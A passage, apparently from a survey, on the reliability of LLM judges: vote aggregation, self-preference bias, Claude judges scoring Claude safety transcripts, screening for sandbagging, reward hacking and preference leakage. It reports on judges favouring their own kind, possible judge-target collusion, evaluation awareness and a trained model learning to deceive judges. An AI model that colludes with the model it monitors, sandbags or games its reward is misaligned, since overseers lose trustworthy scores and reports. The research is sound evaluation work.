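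A plain vote count ignores which judges usually agree with each other, and this information can be useful. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model that physicists developed to describe magnets. If each vote J is 0 or 1, the probability of a set of votes on an item with a given true label is proportional to

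exp(Σ hᵢJᵢ + Σ WᵢⱼJᵢJⱼ)

where the first sum runs over judges and the second over pairs of judges. The number hᵢ describes how readily judge i votes 1, and Wᵢⱼ how strongly judges i and j tend to vote 1 together. Both can differ between items whose true label is 0 and items whose true label is 1. Ordinary weighted voting assumes that every W is zero.

Balasubramanian and colleagues' poster for the paper gives an example with three judges. The second and third tend to agree when the true label is 0 and to disagree when it is 1. In content moderation, where 0 means harmless and 1 means toxic, this might happen if both flag harmless comments that contain swearing but each detects a different kind of abuse. If the first judge passes a comment and the other two flag it, the majority verdict is "toxic". But the agreement between those two is evidence that the comment is harmless, and it can outweigh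 their votes.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges won't always fix the errors of a method that assumes independence. Suppose that about 60% of judges vote "harmless" on every harmless comment. On toxic comments, about 90% vote the same way, usually for "toxic" but sometimes for "harmless". With a large enough panel, a 90% vote for "harmless" can only come from a toxic comment. A method that assumes independence will treat that vote as overwhelming evidence that the comment is harmless, and adding judges will only strengthen the wrong conclusion.

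The test of this method used ten judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The method estimated the judges' tendencies from between 1,000 and 3,000 items, without using any correct labels.

| Task | Plain majority | Weighted majority | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
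| Whether a news summary is accurate | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.1% |

These large gains count against Kohli's conclusion that how a team counts the votes hardly matters. Kohli predicted that such methods would meet the same limit but didn't test any. However, the main results compare the Ising model with other ways of voting, and a single good judge might have done just as well.

The toxicity task is the closest to safety, and whether judges came from the same company mattered more there than in Kohli's tests. Balasubramanian and colleagues report in their poster that the average W was 0.44 to 0.57 between judges from the same company, depending on the company, and 0.30 between judges from different companies. Mixing suppliers may therefore be worth the effort, at least for judging toxicity.

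*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that judges' scores depend on both the true quality of an answer and other things that several judges respond to, such as length or style. The method looks for patterns of variation shared by many judges' scores and treats the strongest one as quality. On 12 public benchmarks, it reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges. A reduction of that size would lower a panel's error rate from 20% to just under 15%.

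CARE assumes that the strongest pattern shared by the judges' scores is quality, and it fails if that is wrong. If every judge's scores depend more on length than on correctness, the method will recover the length of each answer instead of its quality. Zhao and colleagues recognise this and suggest using a small set of human-rated items as a check when the assumption is in doubt.

*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) shows that one corrupted judge can badly distort a panel's score under the usual methods of combining scores, and proposes a more robust method. This method is useful if, say, one judge refuses to score violent material, but it offers little protection against a fault that most of the panel shares.

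All these methods are limited when a harmful answer gets the same votes as a safe one. In the invented case, J and K both pass the fifty harmful stories and 780 of the safe answers. All of these answers get the votes "safe, safe", so no formula that uses only the votes can separate the harmful ones from the safe ones.

### When agreement is a sign of accuracy

Many teams accept the verdicts on which their judges agree and send the rest to people. This makes some sense, because in Kohli's MNLI test the panel was right on 90.9% of the 319 items where all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of the others. But 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, when only about 0.02% would have been if the judges' errors had been independent.

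Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined the related habit of trusting a model because it repeats an answer. Fifty-three people on a graduate course asked three sizes of GPT-4.1 hard science and mathematics questions, fifty times per question, and collected 265,000 answers. A model's most common answer was more likely to be right when the model was more consistent on that question, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59.

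The correlation was weakest for the largest model. On 77% of the science results, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when asked to reason first, was wrong on 28% of the answers that met the same 80% threshold. If a model is consistent about nearly everything, its consistency is weak evidence that any particular answer is right.

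Agreement was more useful for saving money. Ding found that stopping once the answers agreed reduced the number of samples by 60% with no increase in errors.

Most of this concerns one model agreeing with itself, but Ding also ran a small comparison of models from different companies. On 15 science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer ten times, about twice as often as expected by chance. These models are no longer current. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), a reanalysis, notes that in the original data, the participants all wrote their own prompts and nobody recorded which model snapshots they used. When Ding repeated part of the experiment with dated snapshots, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the smaller model but no more accurate.

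A stricter rule is to accept an answer only if every judge approves it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested this rule on SQL database queries. Six open-weight models each wrote one query for each of 82 tasks, for a total of 492. A query counted as correct if it returned the right results on ten different databases. The same six models then judged the queries in every possible committee of one to six members.

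Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Pairs and trios that had to agree unanimously did slightly better. The best accepted just under 60% of wrong queries and almost every correct one. If three judges each accepted 60% of wrong queries and their errors were independent, they would unanimously accept only 22%. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected many more correct ones.

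A committee's membership mattered as well as its size. Committees that included the two OpenAI models were often among the best of their size, and those that included weaker models were often among the worst. The exact rates are uncertain because five of the six models got nearly every task right, which can't have left many wrong queries to test the judges on.

Requiring unanimous approval suits safety work in principle, since passing a dangerous answer usually does more harm than rejecting a harmless one. But it only helps if at least one judge detects the danger. In the invented case, requiring both J and K to approve each answer still lets through all fifty harmful stories, and it rejects 160 safe answers, twice as many as either judge would reject alone.

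### How many human labels a judge can save

Statistical correction works even with a single judge, so it doesn't need independent judges, but it does need human labels. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) found an upper limit on how much using a judge can reduce the number of labels needed.

Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. The verdicts then account for a share ρ² of the variation in the true labels. If the judge has scored an unlimited number of answers, the only uncertainty left comes from the remaining share, 1 − ρ². Since the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of labels, using the judge is equivalent to multiplying the human labels by

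1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better if the labels come from a random sample and the method uses only the scores.

A judge can agree with people on most answers and still have a low ρ. Judge J gives the right verdict on 95% of chatbot A's answers but misses most of the harmful ones, so ρ² is only about 0.16 and the multiplier is about 1.19. However many of J's verdicts are added to 100 human labels, the resulting estimate is no more precise than one from about 119 human labels alone.

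The main theorem covers judges that are right at least half the time but no more often than the model they judge. For these judges, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the multiplier can't exceed 2. Such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels a team needs.

To see why, take a model that answers 900 questions correctly and 100 incorrectly, and a judge that also makes 100 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it catches all 100 bad answers, in which case its mistakes are all good answers marked as bad. Even in this best case, only half of the 200 answers it rejects are bad. Here ρ² is 0.44 and the multiplier is 1.8. As the model and the judge both become more accurate, the best possible multiplier gets closer to 2 but never reaches it.

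If a judge makes a fraction ε of the model's mistakes, it can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. A judge with half as many mistakes as the model could therefore reduce the labels needed to a quarter at best. In tests on the MMLU exam and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found factors below 2 for almost every pairing of judge and model, and often well below. The main exception was when the best models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

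On questions with right answers, the limit matters most for the newest models, since they are likely to be better than any available judge. In safety testing, the limit applies whenever the judge's accuracy is no higher than the share of the model's answers that are safe. If a model gives safe answers 99% of the time, a judge must be right more than 99% of the time to escape the limit, and this requirement rises as models become safer. Measuring a 1% failure rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 human labels, and with a judge that falls short of the requirement, it still takes at least about 750.

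The same limit applies to a panel, because the theorem holds for any source of verdicts. A panel can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half only if it is, as a whole, right more often than the model being evaluated.

The limit doesn't apply to tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, if the judge is more accurate as a result. Choosing which answers to label can also help. Dorner and colleagues divided MMLU by subject and found that judges still rarely did better than a factor of two within a subject, but the division itself can make the same number of labels more informative. In the invented case, 15 labels chosen at random could easily miss every harmful story. If lab A suspects that its judge is too lenient about stories and chooses all 15 from the story prompts, all 15 will be harmful.

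## Whether judges favour their own output

Most of the errors described so far would affect an answer regardless of who wrote it. A judge may also show self-preference, which means rating its own output above equally good output from others. Judges clearly pick their own answers often. The dispute is over how often those answers are better, and how often the judge would have made the same mistake with anyone's answer.

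### Recognition and preference in news summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model summarised 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain summaries by people. Each model then received unlabelled pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person. It was asked separately which summary was better and which one it had written. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time when the summaries were swapped, and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time.

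All three models recognised their own summaries more often than chance, and GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. All three also tended to favour their own summaries, which can be shown without human ratings. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 applied the same standards to the same pairs of summaries, and GPT-4 preferred its own 70% of the time, GPT-3.5 would prefer its own 30% of the time. For each pair of models, the two rates instead added up to more than 100%.

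Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them. To test this, they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. Training on only 500 articles brought accuracy above 90%. The better a version recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' lengths or counting vowels, followed the same relationship. Judges preferred the retrained models' summaries to the original ones only 46% of the time, so the training hadn't simply made the models write better summaries.

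The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove recognition causes preference. A model that has learned to pick its own summary in answer to one question may just do the same for a similar question.

In their last experiment, which needed no training, they told the judge who had written each summary, sometimes truthfully and sometimes with the names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. Swapping the names made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either collection. The effect therefore appeared in two of the six combinations of model and collection, which is suggestive but doesn't show that it holds generally.

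### When the judge's answer really is better

GPT-4 was a far stronger model than Llama 2, so a fair judge would also have preferred many of its summaries. The sums above 100% show that some bias exists, but not how much each judge contributes. News summaries have no answer key against which to measure each judge's bias.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks whose answers can be checked: 500 mathematics problems, exam questions from MMLU, and short programs that they could run. Each of eleven open-weight judges compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models. To separate legitimate from harmful self-preference, the researchers looked at questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

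Stronger models voted for their own answers more often, and those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own answer in mathematics, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. On the other two tasks, the figures for the largest Qwen and Llama models were between 81% and 89%. Models that were better at a task also tended to be better at judging it, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90.

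However, when its own answer was the wrong one, Qwen2.5 72B chose it 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on MMLU. On both tasks, the more accurate models tended to choose their own wrong answers more often.

Both results can hold because strong models seldom lose. Suppose that a judge is right on 96 questions and its rival is right on the other four. If the judge votes for itself on all 96 and on three of the four, 97% of its votes for itself are legitimate, and the other 3% would barely affect a leaderboard. But anyone who relies on this judge to catch its own mistakes will catch only one of the four.

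Most uses of judges involve open-ended answers, which can't be checked against a known correct answer. For these, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used "gold judgments", the majority vote of three models that were not under test (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). The paper's bias score is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which the gold judgment picks that judge's answer.

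Qwen2.5 72B gave itself 52.3% of the wins against Llama 3.1 70B, 2.2 points less than the 54.5% the gold judges gave it. Llama gave itself 50.0% of the wins in the same comparisons, while the gold judges gave it 45.5%, a bias of 4.5 points in its own favour. Bias was far larger in small models. Against the same Llama model, it was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion.

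The method depends on the gold judges, and the evidence for them is mixed. On 100 pairs of answers, they gave one model a win rate of 66%, and human annotators gave it 63%. But they agreed with the humans on only 74 of the individual pairs, compared with about 54 expected by chance at those win rates. The bias score uses only the averages, so the close match on win rates is the more relevant check. Still, if the gold judges all favour something that people don't value, the method will count it as quality.

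The choice of gold judges affects how measured bias is divided between the two models being compared, but not the total. In one experiment, the researchers removed DeepSeek-V3 from the gold panel because they wanted it to rewrite answers. The bias score of the base version of Llama 3.1 70B then rose from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and that of the 8B version fell from 21.6 to 18.7. The total stayed at 22.0 points because the gold judges' win rates for the two models always add up to 100%. Panickssery and colleagues relied on this same total.

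DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, with little change to their meaning, and the total fell from 22.0 points to 8.6. Much of the bias in these two models therefore seems to come from style. Judges may be recognising their own writing, but the result fits equally well with the simpler idea that the same training shapes both how a model writes and which answers it prefers.

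### Separating a bad judge from a biased one

The two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about large models. In *Beyond the Surface* they were less biased than small ones, while Chen, Wei and colleagues found that they were more likely to defend their own wrong answers. A formula in Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, shows how both can be true. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better, u the probability that it votes for itself when its answer is worse, and v the probability that it votes for itself when its answer is better. Then

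bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − v)

The first term is unearned credit, and the second is merit that the judge fails to recognise. If a judge's answer is better 70% of the time, and it votes for itself 40% of the time when its answer is worse and 90% of the time when it is better, then

bias = 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05

The judge awards itself 75% of the wins when it deserves 70%. If it recognised its better answers only 83% of the time, its overall bias would be about zero, although it would still vote for itself just as often when its answer was worse. An overall bias near zero can therefore hide many of these undeserved votes. A strong model also gives few answers that are worse than the alternative, so undeserved votes add little to its overall bias even if it votes for a large share of those answers.

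Roytburg and colleagues' main objection is that even u doesn't measure favouritism. A question that a judge answered wrongly was probably hard for it, so it may be unable to tell which of two answers is right. A judge that chose at random on such questions would pick its own answer half the time without any favouritism.

Their control replaces the judge's answer with another model's. Wherever the judge's answer had lost to an opponent's, they looked for other models whose answers had also lost to that opponent, substituted one for the judge's, and asked the judge to compare again. If several models qualified, they tried them all and averaged the results. The question and opponent stay the same, so only the votes the judge gave its own answer beyond those it gave the substitutes count as self-preference.

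Suppose the judge in the example votes for these substitutes 35% of the time. Then 0.3 × (0.40 − 0.35) = 0.015 of its unearned credit comes from having written the answer itself. Any model with a similarly bad answer would have received the remaining 0.105, so favouritism accounts for only an eighth of the unearned credit.

That is close to what Roytburg and colleagues found when they reran four earlier studies, including the three above, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the control explained 89.6% of the judges' votes for their own worse answers. They attribute that share to "evaluator uncertainty". The average covers very different results, as these five examples show:

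| Judge and task | Cases | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for other models' worse answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 20 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 690 | 42.4% | 39.3% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 210 | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 104 | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

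The 54.1% for Qwen2.5 72B in mathematics is much lower than the 86% that Chen, Wei and colleagues reported. Roytburg and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities, while the earlier study counted final verdicts, and this may explain some of the gap. With only 20 cases, neither figure is precise.

### How the headline figures fit together

Roytburg and colleagues report in their abstract that 51% of earlier findings remain statistically significant, and in their introduction that 50% do not. In the detailed results, 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task (52%) remain significant and 26 (48%) do not, so "about half" fits all of these figures. The share of experiments with no bias or negative bias is 44% in the introduction but 39% (21 of 54) in the detailed results.

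The 89.6% matches the average percentage reduction across the 50 results for open-weight judges, excluding four for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This average somewhat overstates the reduction because results that fall below zero count as reductions of more than 100%, such as 167% for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU. If every negative result counted as zero, the control would explain about 85% of the total.

Losing statistical significance also doesn't mean that a bias is absent. Qwen2.5 7B favoured its own wrong answers in mathematics by 9.4 points, but with 29 cases the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold. Llama 3.1 8B's difference on programming passed the threshold but was only one point, too small to matter.

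The remaining bias is large enough to matter. In the 28 significant results, judges voted for a worse answer about 41% of the time on average when it was their own and about 31% of the time when it was another model's. Looking only at significant results exaggerates this gap a little. The bias is strongest in some of the larger models, particularly on MMLU, and the Qwen models show it most consistently.

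The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are the most surprising, because results from these two models helped start the debate. On news summaries, both favoured other models' losing summaries about 18 to 23 points more than their own. This probably shouldn't be read as a reversal of the 2024 finding, because the control only ensures that the substitute lost to the same opponent, not that it lost by a similar margin. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer models, and may well have been better. GPT-5, a model from the same company as both judges, decided which summaries had lost.

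### Favouring the author or favouring the answer

A judge that wrongly rates B as the correct answer to an exam question will tend to vote for any answer that argues for B, whichever model wrote it. If the substitutes chose C or D, this mistake will look like self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, programming and MMLU, eight of the eleven judges showed no preference for their own version, but Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B still preferred theirs by 8 to 13 points. Since the final answers were the same, these three preferences must have come from the wording or the reasoning.

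That is the best evidence in these studies for a preference that quality and belief don't explain, though its size is uncertain. In another check, the researchers used only the two substitute models closest to the judge in overall accuracy, and the excess for the same three judges was between 2 and 8 points, with standard errors of 3 to 4.

The control also misses one kind of partiality. Roytburg and colleagues apply their significance tests only to cases where the judge's answer was worse, on the grounds that a vote for a better answer is deserved. But a judge can also be partial by recognising its own good answers more reliably than those of other models. Suppose the judge in the example votes for its own better answers 90% of the time and for a rival's better answers 85% of the time. A rival that deserves to win 70% of its comparisons would score 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70, while the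 judge, if it deserved to win just as often, would score 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.75. More than two-thirds of that five-point advantage comes from answers that deserved to win.

The most popular remedy has been to ask the judge to reason before it votes. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that this made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, especially judges trained to write long chains of reasoning. Under the author swap, the benefit is much less clear. Reasoning cut Llama 3.3 70B's excess on MMLU from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but raised Qwen2.5 14B's in mathematics from −2.8 to 18.4. In *Beyond the Surface*, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 32B favoured itself by 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary version. Reasoning probably makes judges more accurate but not reliably more impartial.

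The term "evaluator uncertainty" may also make the other 89.6% sound more harmless than it is. The control shows that a judge would have given most of those votes to another model's wrong answer too, but not that the judge was guessing. A judge that confidently shares another model's misconception would produce the same result, and judges give higher scores to models that make the same mistakes they do.

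Shared mistakes are arguably a worse problem than favouritism for a group that relies on one judge. In the worked example, removing all favouritism from the judge would still leave 0.105 of its 0.12 in unearned credit. A team can avoid favouritism by never letting a model judge itself, but that doesn't prevent a shared mistake, because the judge will make the same mistake about every model it grades.

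### When a company's own model grades its safety tests

All these experiments used general tasks, and most of the models are now old. Anthropic has tested newer models on safety judgments. Its automated audits use Claude models to score transcripts of other Claude models' behaviour. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview raises the possibility that the judge could "intentionally or accidentally, collude with the target model".

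Anthropic had a weaker model produce transcripts of an agent at work. In some, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Each model under test then scored how safe the behaviour was. The prompt attributed the transcript to either Claude or another company's leading model, and Anthropic measured whether scores were more lenient when the transcript was attributed to Claude.

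Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, gave measurably higher scores to transcripts it believed were Claude's, especially when its instructions reminded it that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favoured such transcripts in three of the four versions of the test. The difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and less than 0.1 for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was not significantly different from zero.

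This repeats the swapped-names experiment from 2024 on a much more relevant task, and the results for the stronger models offer some limited reassurance. If telling a judge that Claude wrote a transcript hardly changes the score it gives, then recognising Claude's style probably won't make the judge favour the transcript much more.

The test can't detect a bias that doesn't depend on who the judge thinks the author is. Every transcript came from a small, Haiku-class Claude model, which Anthropic chose because it was different from all the models under test, so no judge would recognise its own work. But if Claude judges are lenient about the way Claude models write or reason, they will have been equally lenient under both names, and comparing the scores would not show it. The experiments with rewritten answers and with matching wrong answers suggest that this is the kind of bias to worry about.

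A judge might also notice that somebody is testing it for bias, since the prompt names the author for no obvious reason. Recent Claude models often detect tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, Anthropic's own analysis found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. Nobody knows whether these audit figures carry over to models acting as judges. cheema also complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changes behaviour.

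Anthropic has continued to cover the subject in later reports, including a section on "self-recognition bias" in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The April figures do not cover any Claude models released since Mythos Preview.

A bias of up to 0.2 points cancels out if Anthropic compares two Claude models and the judge favours both equally. It doesn't cancel in comparisons between companies, where 0.2 points could reverse the order of models as closely matched as the GPT-4.1 versions in the Petri audits. An outside team can easily end up with this problem if it lets its coding agent choose the judge.

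Judges' scores also determine which transcripts people read. To look for sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on a test, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score 1,000 transcripts of Mythos Preview taking dangerous-capability tests. A researcher then read the twenty that scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging or above 3 for anything else concerning, and judged that one showed behaviour related to sandbagging. Sonnet 4.6 had shown noticeable favouritism in three of four versions of the bias test, but the thresholds were low enough that a few tenths of a point of leniency would have hidden few concerning transcripts. However, if Sonnet doesn't recognise some form of sandbagging, any transcripts showing only that form would have been among the 980 left unread.

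Reading a random sample of the unread transcripts would be an easy precaution against missing a widespread problem. If a researcher read 100 of them and found nothing wrong, Anthropic could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the rest were affected, though that could still mean more than twenty bad transcripts.

Using another company's judge should remove any favouritism based on names or on the judge's own style. It works less well if the model under test was trained on that judge's output, because judges can favour such models too (preference leakage). It also does not help with mistakes that both companies' models make.

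The author swap could show which of these problems a company has. It would need transcripts from Claude and from other companies' models, with the names removed, in which people have confirmed misbehaviour of similar seriousness. If Claude scored the Claude transcripts more leniently than the rest and an outside judge did not, Anthropic should stop using Claude to grade Claude. If both judges scored the same transcripts leniently, changing the judge wouldn't help, and people would have to read more of the transcripts themselves.

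## What a shared judge passes on to the models it trains

In the invented case, both chatbots learned to write the kind of text that judge J overrated, and J then overrated their outputs. The same can happen even if a judge has no consistent bias.

### Why a judge can't check its own training

One simple way to train a model with a judge is to have the model write several answers to each prompt, then train it on the one the judge scores highest. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and the judge gives each a score S = Q + E, where Q is the answer's true quality and E is the judge's error. Also assume that Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

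1. The variance of S is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41.
2. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning answer's score is therefore about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 on average.
3. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The winning answer's true quality is about 1.25, and the other 1.25 is error.

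The judge's scores show a gain of about 2.50, twice the real gain. Its errors averaged zero over all the answers, so a check on a random sample would have found no bias. The bias comes from keeping the answers it scored highest. People can detect this bias only by labeling answers that the judge selected or that the trained model wrote.

A second judge estimates the true gain better if it makes different errors. If its errors also have a variance of 1, and their correlation with the first judge's errors is r, the gain it measures will be 1.25 + 1.25r. This equals the true gain of 1.25 when r = 0, but is about 1.87, or 50% too high, when r = 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, since Kohli measured 0.60 between Claude and Gemini on a reading test. With r = 0.5, using both judges from the start and keeping the answer with the best average score would increase the true gain only from 1.25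 to about 1.33.

In real training runs, models also tend to score higher with the judge that supplied the reward than with other judges. *How2Everything* (2026) trained three models to write how-to procedures, then also scored them with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Gain under the training judge | Gain under GPT-5 | Gain under Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 13.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
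| Qwen3 8B | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 10.6 | 11.1 | 6.8 |

Five of the six outside gains are smaller, but all six are substantial, so the training clearly did some good. It is harder to tell how much, because the judges' scores may be spread differently, and because the second judge's scores in the worked example reproduced 75% of the gain when only half of it was real.

In a smaller test, *Autorubric* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash as both reward source and final judge and found a gain of 0.039. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance on 81 prompts. The two judges also scored different sets of answers, so this result is weak evidence either way.

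### When more training makes a model worse

In the worked example, choosing from more answers always improves true quality, though by less than the judge's scores indicate. In real training, true quality can fall while the score keeps rising, which is called reward over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration, by Gao and colleagues in 2023. They used a fixed reward model in place of human raters and trained a model against an imitation of it. As training moved the model further from its starting point, the fixed reward model's score rose at first, then declined. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), picking the best of many answers can produce the same rise and fall.

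Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues followed this process criterion by criterion in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate gpt-oss-120b in others. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

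With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of measured progress that came from the judge's mistakes rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained under GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained under gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

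This supports the case for one good judge, but two further results count against it. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, yet the different kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. For example, both judges often passed an answer that met only one of two required conditions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a general weakness of judging by rubric, but both judges came from OpenAI, so they may also share a weakness particular to that company's models.

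The rubric was also a problem. In the medical run with the better judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but much longer and less accurate. Groups that share a rubric can therefore share its faults even if they use different judges.

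A team can watch for over-optimisation by scoring the model with a second judge throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias in either judge only shifts that judge's score curve up or down, so it can't explain one curve rising while the other falls. But if the model learns to exploit a fault that both judges share, the two curves will rise together. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for example, a small model trained under one judge learned to write answers that also deceived other judges, and it won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on a popular benchmark.

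### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that it never scored in training, if a related model wrote that model's training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, distinguish three ways in which the data generator and the judge can be related:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developers built it from the other's weights or trained it on the other's output.
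- They belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. Then they compared the trained models in pairs, using the three models that had written the answers as judges.

Their leakage score measures how much more often a judge picks its own student than the two judges pick that student on average. Suppose two students are equally good, and each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%. Each student averages 50%, and 60% is a fifth more than 50%, so the score is 20%.

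With GPT-4o and Gemini as the judges and Mistral as the student, the score was 23.6%. That corresponds to each judge giving its own student about 62% of the wins. The researchers then varied the relationship:

| Data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
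| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral student that had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training data for a new Mistral. The bias hardly faded after this extra generation. Mixing in other training data reduced the bias score roughly in proportion to the amount added, with no clear threshold.

How a model learns from the judge seems to matter more. When the generators only chose between pairs of answers, and the students were trained on those choices with direct preference optimization, the score was 5.2%. Training on a model's text passes on much more of its style than training on its labels. So if DeepSeek used Claude for grading, as reported, Claude would probably favour DeepSeek's models less than if they had been trained on Claude's answers.

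Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero for both students. This could mean there was no leakage, or it could mean the two judges favour the same style. In the second case, each judge would favour both students, and the score would not show this because it only detects differences between the judges.

The main experiment has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. Li and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-4 on pairs of answers that people had judged, where one answer came from a related model such as Vicuna. GPT-4's rate of wrongly preferring the related model's answer was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. This is better evidence that some of the preference is undeserved. But the practical effect may be modest, because Vicuna models ranked only 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard with a GPT-4 judge than on one based on human votes.

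Preference leakage is hard to detect because judges can't reliably identify answers from their own students, the models trained on their outputs. When Li and colleagues tested this, the judges did about as well as guessing, or worse. But a small classifier trained for the task identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of the model that generated the training data. Judges apparently respond to these traces without being able to identify them. Outsiders usually can't look up which model generated a student's training data either, because developers rarely publish that data.

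Rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. But on the pairs with human labels, neither paraphrasing nor warning the judge about the bias helped. Calibrating the judge on a separate set of answers reduced the 17.8 points to 7.3.

The models in these experiments are old. A more recent paper, *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026), uses one judge for training and another for testing. The researchers acknowledge that this can't remove similarities that come from the two judges' original training.

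### Traits hidden in unrelated data

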